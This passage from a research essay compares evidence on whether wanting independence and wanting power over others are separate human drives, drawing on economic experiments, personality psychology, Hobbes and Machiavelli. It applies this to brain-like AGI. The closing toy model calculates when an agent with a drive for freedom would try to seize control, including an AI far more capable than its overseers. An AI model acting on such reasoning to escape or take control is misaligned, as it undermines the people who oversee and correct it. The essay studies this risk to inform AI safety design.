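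On average, players valued the right to decide at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes, on top of what it could earn them. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of players, depending on the treatment and the statistical model. There was only weak evidence that people enjoyed having a choice or having power over the other player. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) also split the value of the right to decide into freedom, power and non-dependence on others. According to *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017), an earlier version of that work agreed with Neri and Rommeswinkel that people won't pay to affect someone else's earnings when the effect is only probabilistic.

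Neri and Rommeswinkel use the same idea to reinterpret older experiments on trust. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people demand a larger premium for letting another person settle their earnings than for letting a randomising device do it. They attributed this to a fear of betrayal, but acknowledged that people might simply dislike giving up control to someone else. Butler and Miller found that the premium depends on whether the other person can act on purpose. These experiments bear on the dispute between Pettit and his critics, because they suggest that people mind being subject to someone else's will more than being subject to chance. They don't test the case of the kindly master, though, because participants knew the other person might choose badly.

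### Paying for power over others alone

In all the economic experiments so far, the players' own earnings depended on who made the decision. A drive for power could easily have gone unnoticed because people also had their own money to protect. Pikulina and Tergiman removed this dependence in their Power Game, published in 2020. One player can either leave herself and a stranger with $12.30 each, or pay a fee to choose any amount between $0 and $16.30 for the stranger. The fee varies between rounds from minus 25 cents, when the experimenters pay her to choose, to $2. Her own earnings are certain either way, so paying the fee can't protect her from anyone.

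Ana might still pay because she wants the stranger to have more money, or less, so the game has another part to check for this. Suppose Ana pays $1 and gives the stranger $15, which leaves her with $11.30. Later she chooses between two fixed outcomes. In the first, she gets $11.30 and the stranger gets $15. In the second, both get $12.30. If she paid the dollar because she wanted the stranger to have $15, she should pick the first. If she picks the second, it seems she didn't care much about the stranger getting $15 and had paid for the chance to choose the amount.

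About 28% of players gave up more than 10% of their potential earnings to choose how much the stranger got, but gave up nothing when doing so would bring about the same outcome without giving them more choice. Pikulina and Tergiman estimate that 36% of players valued power, including those who also cared about the stranger's earnings, while 47% cared only about their own money. Those who paid for power alone weren't consistently kind or cruel. The amounts they chose for the stranger covered almost the whole range, whereas nearly 94% of the players who cared about the stranger's earnings always gave the maximum.

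Variations on the game helped to rule out other explanations. When a charity replaced the stranger, almost nobody paid for power alone, although the range of amounts was the same, which suggests that the players weren't just paying for more options. Almost nobody paid when the fee made a computer pick the stranger's earnings at random, so players wanted to choose a person's earnings themselves. When the maximum was lowered to $12.30, so that players could no longer be generous, the same share paid, but they paid less. The wish for power therefore seems stronger when power includes the ability to do some good.

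Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) object in *Who wants Power?* that players in the Power Game always have some say over the stranger, since even a player who doesn't pay decides that both will get $12.30. The game can therefore show that people want more power, but not that they prefer some power to none. In their own experiment, with 1,800 people in six countries, each participant first chooses repeatedly between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving them an unequal split, such as 3,000 and 1,400. A computer adjusts the smaller number until she likes both splits equally. She can then pay to choose between these two splits for two new strangers, or leave the choice to another participant. Because she likes both splits equally and earns nothing from either, any money she pays must be for being the one who chooses.

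The results cover 1,514 people, because the others never revealed a pair of options that they liked equally. Of these, 41.4% paid to choose, 39.8% were indifferent, and 18.8% paid to avoid choosing. Those who paid for power gave up 8.2% of their money on average, and those who paid to avoid it gave up 4.7%. People who paid more for power also tended to view authoritarian government more favorably and to care less about equality.

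This method's weak point is its first step. If the computer misjudges which options a participant likes equally, she might pay to get the one she prefers and appear to value power. Gomez-Martinez and Herz accept that this would exaggerate the result, so they repeated their analyses on the 1,005 people whose first-step choices were perfectly consistent.

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let players decide how much power to buy. Each player could spend up to $2 of her own money in steps of 5 cents, and the more she spent, the further she could move the stranger's earnings from $12.30. In some rounds she could only raise them, in others she could only lower them, and in others she could do either. Gidseg could therefore see whether people bought power they didn't use. Suppose each dollar lets Ana raise the stranger's earnings by up to $4. If she spends a dollar but raises them by only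 $2, she could have spent 50 cents, so she has wasted the other 50 unless she enjoyed having the extra options.

Players often bought more power than they used. Gidseg sorted them into four types. The players she called benevolent (28%) never lowered the stranger's earnings, and those she called malevolent (10%) never raised them. The capricious players (37%) did both at least once, and left the most power unused. The selfish players (24%) bought power at most once.

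In another version, players paid to control the stranger's worthless "points", and many paid as much as they had paid to control money. It also made no difference whether a player knew for certain that her choices would count, or whether the stranger would see them. Gidseg concludes that people enjoyed being able to choose someone else's outcome, whether or not that person saw their choice.

In the points version, someone who spends 20 cents to change a stranger's worthless score may enjoy power over people, or may be bored and curious about what the buttons do. Pikulina and Tergiman's charity and random variants are better evidence against boredom, because bored players would presumably have paid in those too.

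All three teams call the value of power in their experiments "intrinsic", meaning that people want power for its own sake. An intrinsic value isn't necessarily innate, because people may have learned to like being in charge.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the four experiments that try to measure the value of power itself.

| Experiment | What players pay for | Are their own earnings at risk from someone else? | Main result |
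|---|---|---|---|
| Neri and Rommeswinkel | A better chance of making a decision that affects both players | Yes | Dislike of interference best explains 56–77% of players |
| Pikulina and Tergiman | Choosing a stranger's earnings | No | 28% pay for power alone |
| Gomez-Martinez and Herz | Dividing points between two strangers instead of leaving it to someone else | No | 41% pay to choose and 19% pay not to |
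| Gidseg | A wider range of options for a stranger's earnings or points | No | About 75% buy power more than once |

Neri and Rommeswinkel found little liking for power, while the other three found a lot. The main reason is probably the difference shown in the third column, whether another player threatens your earnings. When he does, you care more about keeping him from deciding than about deciding for him. The desire to decide for him is weaker and becomes visible when nobody threatens your earnings, so failing to detect it under threat doesn't show that people lack it.

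Neri and Rommeswinkel's model assigns each player the one motive that best explains their bids, so a player who strongly disliked interference and mildly enjoyed power would count only as disliking interference. For between 23% and 44% of players, something else was the better explanation. Not all of these players liked power, but they could include a minority who did, about as large as the one Pikulina and Tergiman found.

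Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that the results agree because people don't value power that works only through chance, which is why their own random variant attracted almost no buyers. But in that variant the computer did the choosing, whereas the winner of the auction made the decision, even though a bid bought only a chance of winning. Gidseg's results also count against the suggestion, because her players paid as much when there was only an equal chance that their choices would count as when it was certain. It seems more likely that people want to make the choice themselves and don't mind much if it might not take effect.

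The three experiments that found a liking for power give different estimates of how common it is, partly because they used different minimum prices. The lowest positive price in the Power Game was 25 cents. Gidseg's players could buy power for 5 cents, and Gomez-Martinez and Herz counted anyone who would pay 10 points, which is less than a penny. More people will buy power at a lower price. The experiments also give different estimates of how many people dislike power. Gidseg thinks such people are very rare, but her players could turn power down for free, so she couldn't measure what they would have paid to avoid it. When Gomez-Martinez and Herz let people pay to avoid power, nearly a fifth did.

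The experiments also differ in what happens when a player refuses power. In the Power Game, a player who doesn't pay leaves the stranger with a fixed $12.30. In the experiment by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, another participant decides instead. Some people might therefore pay because they dislike someone else deciding, even though they don't care what that person decides. This motive would be closer to rivalry than to enjoying command, but it would still be far from wanting independence, since nothing the other participant did could affect them.

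The Power Game results still conflict with the psychologists' finding that influence did nothing to satisfy the desire for power. Part of the explanation may be that the two groups of researchers studied different things. People who want a high position are thinking about jobs, which come with staff, complaints and a boss. The Power Game offers command without any of these, since the stranger never finds out who chose for her. Some people might enjoy deciding what a stranger earns but hate having to explain the decision to her.

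### Flattering answers, small stakes and hidden minorities

The psychological studies rely heavily on what people report about themselves, and "I want to run my own life" sounds better than "I like it when people do what I tell them". If participants shaded their answers in this way, the studies would overstate the importance of independence. *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* reports four preregistered studies, meaning that the methods and analyses were set in advance, with 2,744 participants. People expected someone with a lot of influence to behave less morally, and they expected the same of someone with a lot of independence. This makes the problem of flattering answers a little less serious, but the participants were judging people who had influence or independence, and wanting to have them may sound different.

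Relying on memory is another weakness. Psychologists dispute how reliably recalling an occasion of power changes what people want or do afterwards. The method is safer when researchers only ask what the occasion was like, as Leach and colleagues did, because people usually remember the main features of specific events fairly well. Even then, the effect of the instructions varied a great deal. The estimated difference in felt influence between recalling having control over others and recalling having none was 1.62 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.37 to 2.87. Leach and colleagues sampled people from several countries and think influence may bring more responsibility and less independence in some cultures than in others.

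Economists avoid these problems by observing private choices that cost money, but the sums are tiny. The people who paid for power in the experiment by Gomez-Martinez and Herz gave up about 14 pence on average. Someone might spend that on a whim and never consider giving up a pay rise for the sake of command. But choosing between two divisions of a few pounds among strangers is also a much weaker form of power than running a ward or a country, so it is surprising that people paid anything for it. We can't infer from these figures how much they would pay for greater power.

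The economic findings have held up better so far, in that separate teams using different games have found people willing to pay for power alone, though these were new designs and not exact replications. Gidseg (2026) has since published the code and data from her experiment in *Allures of Power Data*, so others can check or repeat it. The main check on the studies by Lammers and colleagues came from a team that included Lammers, and it undermined the common assumption that influence brings independence.

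The averages in all this research can hide large differences between people. In the experiment by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, the average price for power was only 2.5% of the money that participants had, but two in five participants wanted power and one in five wanted to be rid of it. Similarly, the psychologists' finding that influence doesn't satisfy the desire for power may be right about most people and wrong about a minority who want command.

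That minority probably matters more than its size suggests, because people who like power are more likely to apply for jobs that offer it. If the nurse wants only to set her own shifts, she may lose interest in the promotion when she hears about the paperwork, while a colleague who enjoys telling people what to do will still apply. These results give some support to Machiavelli's distinction between the two desires. But the experiments on power over others removed the players' own earnings from the choice, so they can't show whether the people who paid for command would have paid just as much for independence.

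## Are the two drives separate traits of personality?

The experiments on power don't show whether people who want command also want independence. Personality psychologists study this by measuring both wishes in the same people. If the two wishes were a single trait, meaning one lasting difference between people, a nurse who badly wanted to run the ward would also badly want not to be managed, and any mismatch between her two scores would come from measurement error. If the wishes were unrelated, her ambition would not help predict how she felt about being managed.

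### Murray's two needs

The Harvard psychologist Henry Murray explained personality by a list of needs, and in *Explorations in Personality* (1938) he treated the two wishes as separate needs. The book drew on 50 young male volunteers, according to *Brief life of psychologist Henry A. Murray* (Getz, 2014). Illinois State University's *Henry Murray's needs and presses (environmental pressures)* gives his definitions of twenty needs. People with a need for dominance want to control the people around them and direct what they do and think. People with a need for autonomy want to get free, shake off restraint and resist coercion. These two needs closely match the drive for power and the drive for freedom.

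Murray also listed deference, the wish to yield to an admired superior, as a separate need. His scheme therefore allows for a sergeant who enjoys both obeying and commanding. But defining two things differently doesn't show that they occur separately. For example, any triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, and vice versa, even though the two properties are defined differently.

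### How often the two go together

Later psychologists turned Murray's needs into questionnaires, which made it possible to check whether the two drives are separate. In *Need for Dominance Scale of the Manifest Needs Questionnaire*, Medcof (1988) reviews a study by Mayes and Ganster that found a correlation of 0.29 between a scale for the need for dominance and one for the need for autonomy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Medcof also gave the dominance scale to 118 business students. Those who scored higher tended to be less keen on being controlled by others (−0.31). Four classmates who had worked with each student for at least a month also rated the student's behaviour, and they rated the students who wanted dominance as only slightly more autonomous (0.16).

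If wanting command and wanting independence correlate at about 0.3, about 60% of people who score above the median on one will also score above the median on the other, compared with 50% by chance alone. This assumes that the scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, in which case the share is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation.

| | Wants independence more than most | Wants independence less than most |
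|---|---|---|
| **Wants command more than most** | About 300 | About 200 |
| **Wants command less than most** | About 200 | About 300 |

Around 400 of the 1,000 people are above the median on one drive and below it on the other. Half of them resemble the smallholder who wants the landlord gone but wants no tenants, and the other half resemble the sergeant. Many will be only just above one median and just below the other, so the table doesn't show 400 clear cases.

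Noise in questionnaires also makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Medcof cites 0.70 as the reliability that a research questionnaire should reach, which means roughly that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. If both scales only just reached it, the true correlation would be about 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43, and the 60% would rise to 64%, which would still leave the two wishes far from being one trait.

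The wording of the questions could make the figure too high or too low. Some psychologists define the need for dominance broadly enough to include a desire for autonomy, and a scale built on that definition would automatically correlate with autonomy. Medcof expected the students who wanted dominance to dislike every kind of dependence on others. However, they were no less keen than their classmates to be included in other people's activities, and slightly keener to receive affection. He suggested that taking the initiative with people is more central to the need for dominance than autonomy.

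Autonomy scales have the opposite fault. IPIP, a public collection of personality questions, matches one questionnaire's Autonomy scale with a set of questions labelled "Reclusiveness". Someone who hates having a boss but loves company might score low on such a scale, while a recluse who doesn't mind taking orders might score high. Since people who like to lead usually like company, such a scale would make dominance and autonomy look less related than they are.

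We should also be cautious about relying on questionnaires' separate scales because makers who discard every question that fits two needs will get separate scales whatever people are like. Helmes and Jackson (1977), in *The item factor structure of the Personality Research Form*, analysed answers to a questionnaire based on Murray's needs and found that the questions clustered almost exactly as its design intended. The sixteen questions most closely tied to the dominance cluster were the sixteen on the dominance scale. Helmes and Jackson attributed the clustering to how the questionnaire's makers had defined the needs and chosen the questions.

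### Coercing, being admired and leading

"Dominance" in these questionnaires may not mean what it means in ordinary speech. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) divides the desire for rank into three motives. People with a dominance motive want to force others to do their will. Those with a prestige motive want admiration and respect, mainly for their skills and knowledge. Those with a leadership motive want to take responsibility for a group and direct it towards a shared goal. When 400 people answered questions about all three, a model with a single motive fitted the answers badly. The best-fitting model had three separate motives plus a general wish for power, which accounted for slightly under half of what the answers had in common.

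Correlations between the three motives ranged from 0.27 to 0.53 across the samples. The correlation of 0.29 between dominance and autonomy is near the bottom of this range, so wanting to command others and wanting independence are about as closely related as some pairs of motives that psychologists treat as varieties of one desire for power. By that standard, the drive for freedom is arguably another variety.

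But Suessenbach and colleagues also found that the older dominance scale in the Murray-based questionnaire mostly measures leadership, since it correlated at 0.89 with their leadership scale. Medcof's dominance scale correlates at 0.74 with the same older scale, so the figure of 0.29 probably describes how strongly the wish to take charge is related to the wish for independence. The wish to coerce people, which matters more for safety, could be related to independence more strongly or more weakly.

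The closest thing to a test of whether the two drives are separate traits comes from a scale that measures fear of losing control. Suessenbach and colleagues predicted that people who want to dominate would also want to avoid being dominated, and found a correlation of 0.22 between the desire to dominate and this fear. The correlation was higher for the desire for prestige (0.34) and close to zero for the desire to lead (0.03). Fear of losing control is an imperfect stand-in for the drive for freedom, because a tyrant who dreads a coup would also score high on it. Even so, the low correlation suggests that many people who like to coerce others aren't especially anxious about their own position.

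The motives are also linked to different behaviour. In dictator games, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split, only the dominance motive was independently linked to aggressive and retaliatory choices. Only the leadership motive independently predicted higher rank at work. People with a strong dominance motive also described themselves as more verbally aggressive, while those with a strong leadership motive reported helping others more.

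### Reading motives from stories

Questionnaires depend on what people know and will admit about themselves. Another tradition tries to avoid this problem by having people invent stories about ambiguous pictures, as in the Thematic Apperception Test, which Murray and Christiana Morgan published in 1935. David McClelland and John Atkinson developed the method into a measure of implicit motives, the lasting preferences that steer people without their awareness.

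Researchers needed a rule for deciding which features of a story reveal which motive. Baum's *Validating the Implicit Autonomy Motive* describes how they found one. They aroused a motive in some people and not in others, asked both groups for stories, and kept the features that appeared more often in the aroused group's stories. To arouse the wish for friendship, for example, they had students rate one another's personalities and choose the people they would most like as friends. Scorers then count the same features in anyone's stories. McClelland compared a good test to a thermometer: it should respond when the motive is aroused, as a thermometer responds when someone brings a lighted match closer.

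Suppose a picture shows one man standing in front of a desk and another sitting behind it. One person writes that the seated man is a director who tells his clerk to redo the accounts, and the clerk goes pale. This story scores for power because one character has a strong effect on another. Another person writes that the clerk has just resigned and is thinking about the boat he will live on. This story scores little or nothing for power, although it is entirely about independence.

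In *Implicit motives and basic psychological needs*, Schüler, Baumann and colleagues use this difference to explain why the power motive has no match in self-determination theory. The achievement motive in McClelland's tradition roughly matches the theory's need for competence, and the affiliation motive matches its need for relatedness. But the power motive doesn't match the need for autonomy, because it is a desire to influence other people, while autonomy is a desire to be the origin of one's own actions.

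The two theories also differ over what varies between people. McClelland's followers think that some people want power more than others because they learned in early childhood to enjoy having an effect on people. In self-determination theory, everyone has the same basic needs, and people differ only in how much they want what they need and how much of it they get. *Intrinsic Need Satisfaction*, a paper in that tradition, explains that its measures therefore record how far people's needs are satisfied, not how strong those needs are. Such measures cannot show whether people with stronger needs also want more power.

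Researchers who study the power motive don't always separate wanting power from wanting independence. Schüler and colleagues quote a definition by the psychologist Oliver Schultheiss in which people high in the motive enjoy affecting others and dislike it when others affect them, which puts both drives into one motive. McClelland described a stage of power in which a person is both its source and its target. Researchers have also split the motive into a hope for influence and a fear of weakness, and found more fear of weakness among people of lower social standing. A tenant at the mercy of his landlord might well score high on fear of weakness without wanting power over anybody.

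### A fourth basic motive?

Schüler, Baum and others argue that psychologists should add an implicit autonomy motive to the motives for achievement, affiliation and power. People who want autonomy more than others do should benefit more from getting it, and several experiments fit this prediction. In one, students read descriptions of teaching that was controlling, neutral or supportive of their autonomy. The researchers measured an enzyme in the students' saliva that rises with stress. Students whose stories had shown a strong autonomy motive were less stressed by the supportive teaching than by the other kinds. Students with a weak motive showed the reverse pattern.

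The reversal suggests that some people find it a strain to be left to choose for themselves. This fits the economists' finding that nearly a fifth of people paid to avoid making a decision for others, though deciding for others is a different kind of burden from deciding for oneself.

Schüler and colleagues admit that several questions are still open, including whether the autonomy motive forms in early childhood, stays stable over a lifetime, and has its own hormonal signature, as the other motives are supposed to. Much of the evidence also comes from one network of researchers. Schüler, for example, co-supervised Baum's thesis.

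How the motive is defined matters more than these gaps for distinguishing freedom from power. One definition is a preference for being the cause of one's own actions. Another, which the psychologist Julius Kuhl calls the freedom motive, is a wish to define, preserve and develop oneself. Both are closer to acting willingly, like the junior doctor who agrees with the consultant's order, than to being independent of other people. Murray's need for autonomy, which includes defying authority, is still the better description of the drive for freedom.

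### Values in a circle

Research on values covers many more countries. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz asks people how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives, and sorts the values into ten broad types. He arranges these in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. The ten include self-direction, meaning independent thought and action, and power, meaning status and control over people and resources.

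Self-direction and power are far apart on the circle. Stimulation, hedonism and achievement lie between them in one direction, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), benevolence, tradition, conformity and security in the other. Self-direction conflicts most with conformity, tradition and security, so on this map people who prize their own independence give up some order and obedience. Power conflicts most with universalism and benevolence, so people who prize it give up some concern for others.

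People also rate the importance of the two very differently. Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*, compared average ratings in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, and checked the pattern with schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54. Self-direction was consistently among the three most important values and power among the three least important.

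This is good evidence that people distinguish the two, but weaker evidence about how much they want each, because few people like to call power a guiding principle in their lives, and Schwartz's "power" includes wealth and status as well as control over others. Some of the conflict between values also comes from the way they are scored. Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, to correct for people who call everything important, so nobody can score high on one value without scoring lower on others.

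### The opposite of controlling someone

Another circle describes how people behave towards each other. In Timothy Leary's version, from *Interpersonal Diagnosis of Personality* (1957), one axis runs from love to hate and the other from dominance to submission. The psychologist Lorna Benjamin changed the second axis in *Structural Analysis of Social Behavior* (1974). She separated behaviour that acts on another person from behaviour that responds to one, and gave dominance and submission each their own opposite.

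| | Acting on the other person | Responding to the other person |
|---|---|---|
| **Close control** | Controlling them | Submitting to them |
| **Independence** | Giving them freedom | Going one's own way |

A fifteen-year-old whose mother orders her about may slam her bedroom door. The opposite of ordering her about is obeying her on Leary's axis, but letting her decide for herself on Benjamin's, which is surely closer to what the girl wants. For Benjamin, the opposite of the girl's submitting is going her own way, which she can do without giving her mother orders. Benjamin's table pairs controlling with submitting because each prompts the other.

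The drive for power is a wish to be in the top left of this table, and the drive for freedom is a wish to be in the bottom right. A single line from dominance to submission has no place for the second wish. The smallholder neither rules nor obeys, so he would land in the middle, next to people who don't care whether they rule or obey. A questionnaire built on that line might also score every refusal to submit as a bid for dominance. Freedom and power would then look like the same trait even if they were separate.

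Benjamin's model classifies behaviour, so it can't show how many people have one wish without the other. The correlations are better evidence on that question.

### Traits and mechanisms

A true correlation well below 1 means that something, perhaps a gene, a strict father or ten years in the army, affects one wish more than the other. Some people therefore end up with a strong wish for independence and only a modest wish for command, so the first doesn't require an equally strong wish for the second. This makes it more plausible that a brain-like AGI could have one drive and little of the other.

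Two separate traits can still come from one mechanism. Suppose humans have a single innate circuit that produces a bad feeling whenever someone else blocks their plans. A boy learns to escape the feeling by going off on his own, and his sister learns to escape it by giving orders. As adults, they would score very differently on autonomy and dominance. But a programmer who removed the circuit from a brain-like AGI would remove the source of both drives.

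Separate mechanisms can also produce correlated traits. People with long arms tend to have long legs because some of the same hormones and nutrition affect both. Confidence might similarly make people more willing both to take charge and to refuse an order.

Personality traits also capture only what varies between people. If everyone had an equally strong innate dislike of being controlled, it would affect everyone's life but would not show up in correlations across people. Finding out whether the brain has separate circuits for the two drives requires brain research.

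Dominance is difficult to treat as a personality trait because, as Zeng, Cheng and Henrich point out in *Dominance in Humans*, it is a relation between individuals and not a property of one of them. They use the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals meet over food and each either fights for it or gives way. If both fight, they risk injury. Natural selection can therefore favour animals that use some difference between them, such as size or who arrived first, to decide who fights and who yields. The same animal then fights a smaller rival and gives way to a larger one. Zeng and colleagues expect evolution to have given both winners and losers the psychology to manage this. A questionnaire that asks a sergeant how much he likes giving orders averages over how he treats recruits and how he treats officers, and could miss the rule he uses to decide whom to obey.

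## Does a drive for freedom turn into a drive for power?

A person can want independence far more than power and still end up with power over others, because controlling people is sometimes the surest way to avoid being controlled by them. Suppose a smallholder wants only to be free of his landlord's control. The two may have to share a well, and then only one of them can decide how the water is used. The smallholder may also decide that he will never be safe until he has subdued the landlord. Or he may notice that power over his neighbours would make many things easier, including staying free.

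A man who seeks power over his neighbours only to be safe might give it up once he felt safe, but he might also come to like it. In Byrnes's account of learning, a brain comes to want what has repeatedly led to reward. If the man feels relief each time his neighbours back down, he may start to want them to back down even when they are no threat to him. His drive for freedom will then have produced a learned drive for power. Byrnes also suspects, in *Social status part 2/2* (2024), that humans have an innate drive to feel feared. If so, a man who frightens his neighbours only for safety also gets a second reward from being feared.

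### Shared decisions

Byrnes's *Social status part 1/2* (2024) gives a simple model of conflicts like the one over the well. It describes everyday life as full of small negotiations, such as where two friends should eat or when an employee should deliver a report. One person "leads" to the extent that her preferences predict the outcome better than the other person's do. The two people's shares of leading add up to 100%, and the pair does whatever has the highest value when each person's preferences are weighted by their share.

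In his example, two colleagues, Alice and Beth, have to order one lunch for a meeting. The first two rows show how much each of them would like each option.

| | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 4 |
| Beth | 5 | 2 |
| Combined value if each leads 50% | 4 | 3 |
| Combined value if Alice leads 90% | 3.2 | 3.8 |

If Alice and Beth are equals, they order pizza, because Beth wants pizza more than Alice wants sushi. If Alice is the boss and Beth is an intern, they order sushi. With a share of *w* for Alice and 1 − *w* for Beth, pizza is worth 3*w* + 5(1 − *w*) and sushi is worth 4*w* + 2(1 − *w*), so they order sushi once Alice's share passes 75%.

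Now suppose that Beth doesn't want to boss anyone and only objects to Alice choosing Beth's lunch. To prevent that, Beth has to hold more than a quarter of the lead, and Alice loses every point Beth gains. Alice doesn't get her sushi, and she can't easily tell whether Beth wanted independence or wanted to win.

The same ambiguity arises with a schoolboy called Ned, who hands over his lunch money to a bully, Bud, every day for a month and then refuses. In Byrnes's example, Ned may be unusually hungry that day, or he may have decided to start sticking up for himself. He is trying to lead more in his dealings with Bud only in the second case. Even then he doesn't want anything of Bud's, but the model counts both his refusal and Bud's demand as attempts to lead more.

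People can also clash when neither is trying to get the upper hand. If Alice wants 90% of the lead and Beth wants 20%, the total is 110%, and Alice may find Beth presumptuous although Beth is asking for very little. Byrnes gives the example of a woman of 30 whose mother timidly asks her to break up with her girlfriend. The mother wants perhaps 10% of the decision and the daughter wants all of it. Byrnes sides with the daughter, as most people would, because the decision is about her own life. If she claimed 100% of the decision about where the whole family spends its holidays, she would be claiming power over them. She claims 100% in both cases, so we can't tell which drive is at work without some view about whose decision it is.

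One person's freedom therefore takes something from another person only when they can't divide the decision. Alice and Beth could order both dishes, but the hospital scheduler and the head of surgery can't each have their own plan for Thursday, because the operating theatres have to follow one plan. A scheduler that wanted only not to be overruled would in practice be asking that the head of surgery never have the final say about surgery.

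A commenter on *Social status part 1/2* complained that it presupposes conflict. Byrnes replied that friends obviously look for solutions that suit both of them, and that he had concentrated on the disagreements that remain. The objection does show a limit of the model. Alice's and Beth's shares of leading have a fixed total, but their combined satisfaction depends on what they choose. Pizza gives them 8 units between them, and sushi gives them 6. Beth might therefore gain a good deal of freedom without Alice losing much.

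Byrnes compares these negotiations to a tug-of-war. If both people want more than half the lead, each pulls a little harder than the other until they are shouting, as students choosing a film might. If both want less than half, each becomes more tentative. He thinks the second pattern is more common in most cultures, because pushy people hurt others' feelings and get a bad reputation, while the consequences of being too accommodating are milder. So a person who fears being overruled won't usually try to control everything. But this restraint depends on caring what others think, so an agent that didn't care would lack it.

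### Subduing others for safety

The classic argument that safety requires power over others comes from *Leviathan* (1651), by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes asks how people would live without a government they all feared enough to obey. His argument has five steps.

1. People are roughly equal in ability. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others.
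2. Equal ability gives people equal hopes, so two people who want something that only one can have become enemies.
3. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must therefore expect others to band together and take it, and perhaps his life or liberty too.
4. His most reasonable protection is what Hobbes calls "anticipation". He should master as many people as he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no other power great enough to endanger him.
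5. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would be glad to live "within modest bounds", but if they only defend themselves they won't last long, so they have to expand as well.

In the fifth step, Hobbes claims that people who want only to be left alone are forced to imitate neighbors who have a drive for power. A valley with one ambitious farmer could therefore end up with ten aggressive ones. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He explains that this desire often comes from insecurity rather than greed. A man may be content with moderate power and still need more, because he can't otherwise be sure of keeping what he has.

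In *The Prince*, Machiavelli separated the desire to rule from the desire not to be ruled, and in the *Discourses* he describes how the second leads to the first. In Rome, the nobles and the common people each tried to defend their liberty, and each became overbearing whenever the other side was weak. Machiavelli writes that "while men sought not to fear, they begun to make others fear". He then describes the same change in a single citizen, who at first wants protection from his fellow citizens and from the magistrates. The citizen makes friends by lending money and defending people against the powerful, and nobody stops him because this looks virtuous. Eventually he has so many friends that the magistrates are afraid to offend him, and he can have them judge cases as he likes.

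This citizen never has to decide to become a tyrant. Machiavelli calls such men ambitious, so he may have thought their first wish less modest than it looked, but a timid man could take the same steps. The early steps are also hard to object to, since a republic can hardly forbid its citizens to lend money to their friends.

International relations scholars call a similar trap between states the security dilemma. One state arms itself to be safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm themselves too, and the first state ends up no safer. This can happen even if neither side wants conquest. Hobbes saw the beginnings of this pattern in the kings of his day, who kept forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and sent spies into one another's countries.

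The psychology has some modern support. In a short commentary, *Fear can promote competition, defensive aggression, and dominance complementarity*, Halevy (2023) writes that fear can prompt people to strike first and can push those who already seek power to act dominantly instead of compassionately. If so, fear affects people differently, and someone with a drive for power has further reason to respond to a threat by taking control.

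The weak point in Hobbes's argument is the fourth step, because mastering people isn't the only way to be safe from them. Hobbes points out that people lock their doors at night, and lock their chests even against their own servants and children, to show how little they trust each other. But a lock protects its owner without giving her power over burglars. Similarly, participants in Van Dijke and Poppe's experiments mostly reduced their partner's control over them without increasing their own control over their partner. Hobbes's conclusion holds only where such protections are unavailable or useless, and he would say that locks are fairly useless without a government to punish people who break them.

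An agent that plans ahead may also seek power even if it doesn't fear others, because power helps with almost any goal. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes notes that a leader eats when she is hungry and picks the topic that interests her, so everybody has some reason to want to lead more. Planning can also lead an agent to let someone else lead. Byrnes describes a tourist in a dangerous country who wants her guide to decide where they walk, because the guide knows the local dangers.

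### When is it worth trying to take control?

Someone who fears others still has to consider whether trying to subdue them would work. A small model shows how confident of success different agents would have to be before trying. Suppose freedom is worth 1 to an agent and living under someone else's control is worth 0. If the agent leaves the others alone, they take control of it with probability *p* = 0.2. If it tries to subdue them, the attempt itself takes away *c* = 0.05 and succeeds with probability *s*. The agent stays free if it succeeds and comes under their control if it fails. An agent with a drive for power also enjoys ruling, which adds *d* = 0.5 if it succeeds.

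These numbers are made up, so the pattern matters more than the exact results. An agent tries to take control, or "bids", when bidding is worth more to it than waiting.

| Drives | Value of waiting | Value of bidding | Bids when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1.5*s* − 0.05 | *s* > 0.85 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.57 |
| Freedom only | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | *s* − 0.05 | *s* > 0.85 |
| Power only | 0 | 0.5*s* − 0.05 | *s* > 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10 |
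| Neither | 0 | −0.05 | Never |

An agent with both drives gets 1.5 from success: 1 for freedom and 0.5 for ruling. Waiting is worth 0.8, so trying is better when 1.5*s* − 0.05 > 0.8, which means *s* must be above about 0.57. An agent with only the drive for freedom gets 1 from success, so it must be more than 85% sure of succeeding.

Removing the drive for power therefore makes the agent more cautious, but it changes the agent's decision only when the chance of success is between 57% and 85%. Below that range, the agent wouldn't bid even with the drive, and above it, the agent would bid even without the drive. If an AI became far more capable than the people around it, its chance of success might rise above 85%, and removing the drive would then no longer prevent a bid.

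Removing the drive for freedom but keeping the drive for power has the opposite effect, lowering the threshold from 0.57 to 0.10. The agent no longer minds being under someone's control, so it loses almost nothing by failing. In general, the drive for freedom makes a power-lover more careful as long as *p* is below 1 − *c*/*d*, which is 0.9 here. When *p* is higher, others are so likely to take control anyway that an agent who values freedom has little to lose by bidding.

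The threshold also depends on how dangerous the others are. The next table repeats the calculation with different values of *p*.

| Drives | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Freedom only | 0.55 | 0.85 | Never | Never |
| Power only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

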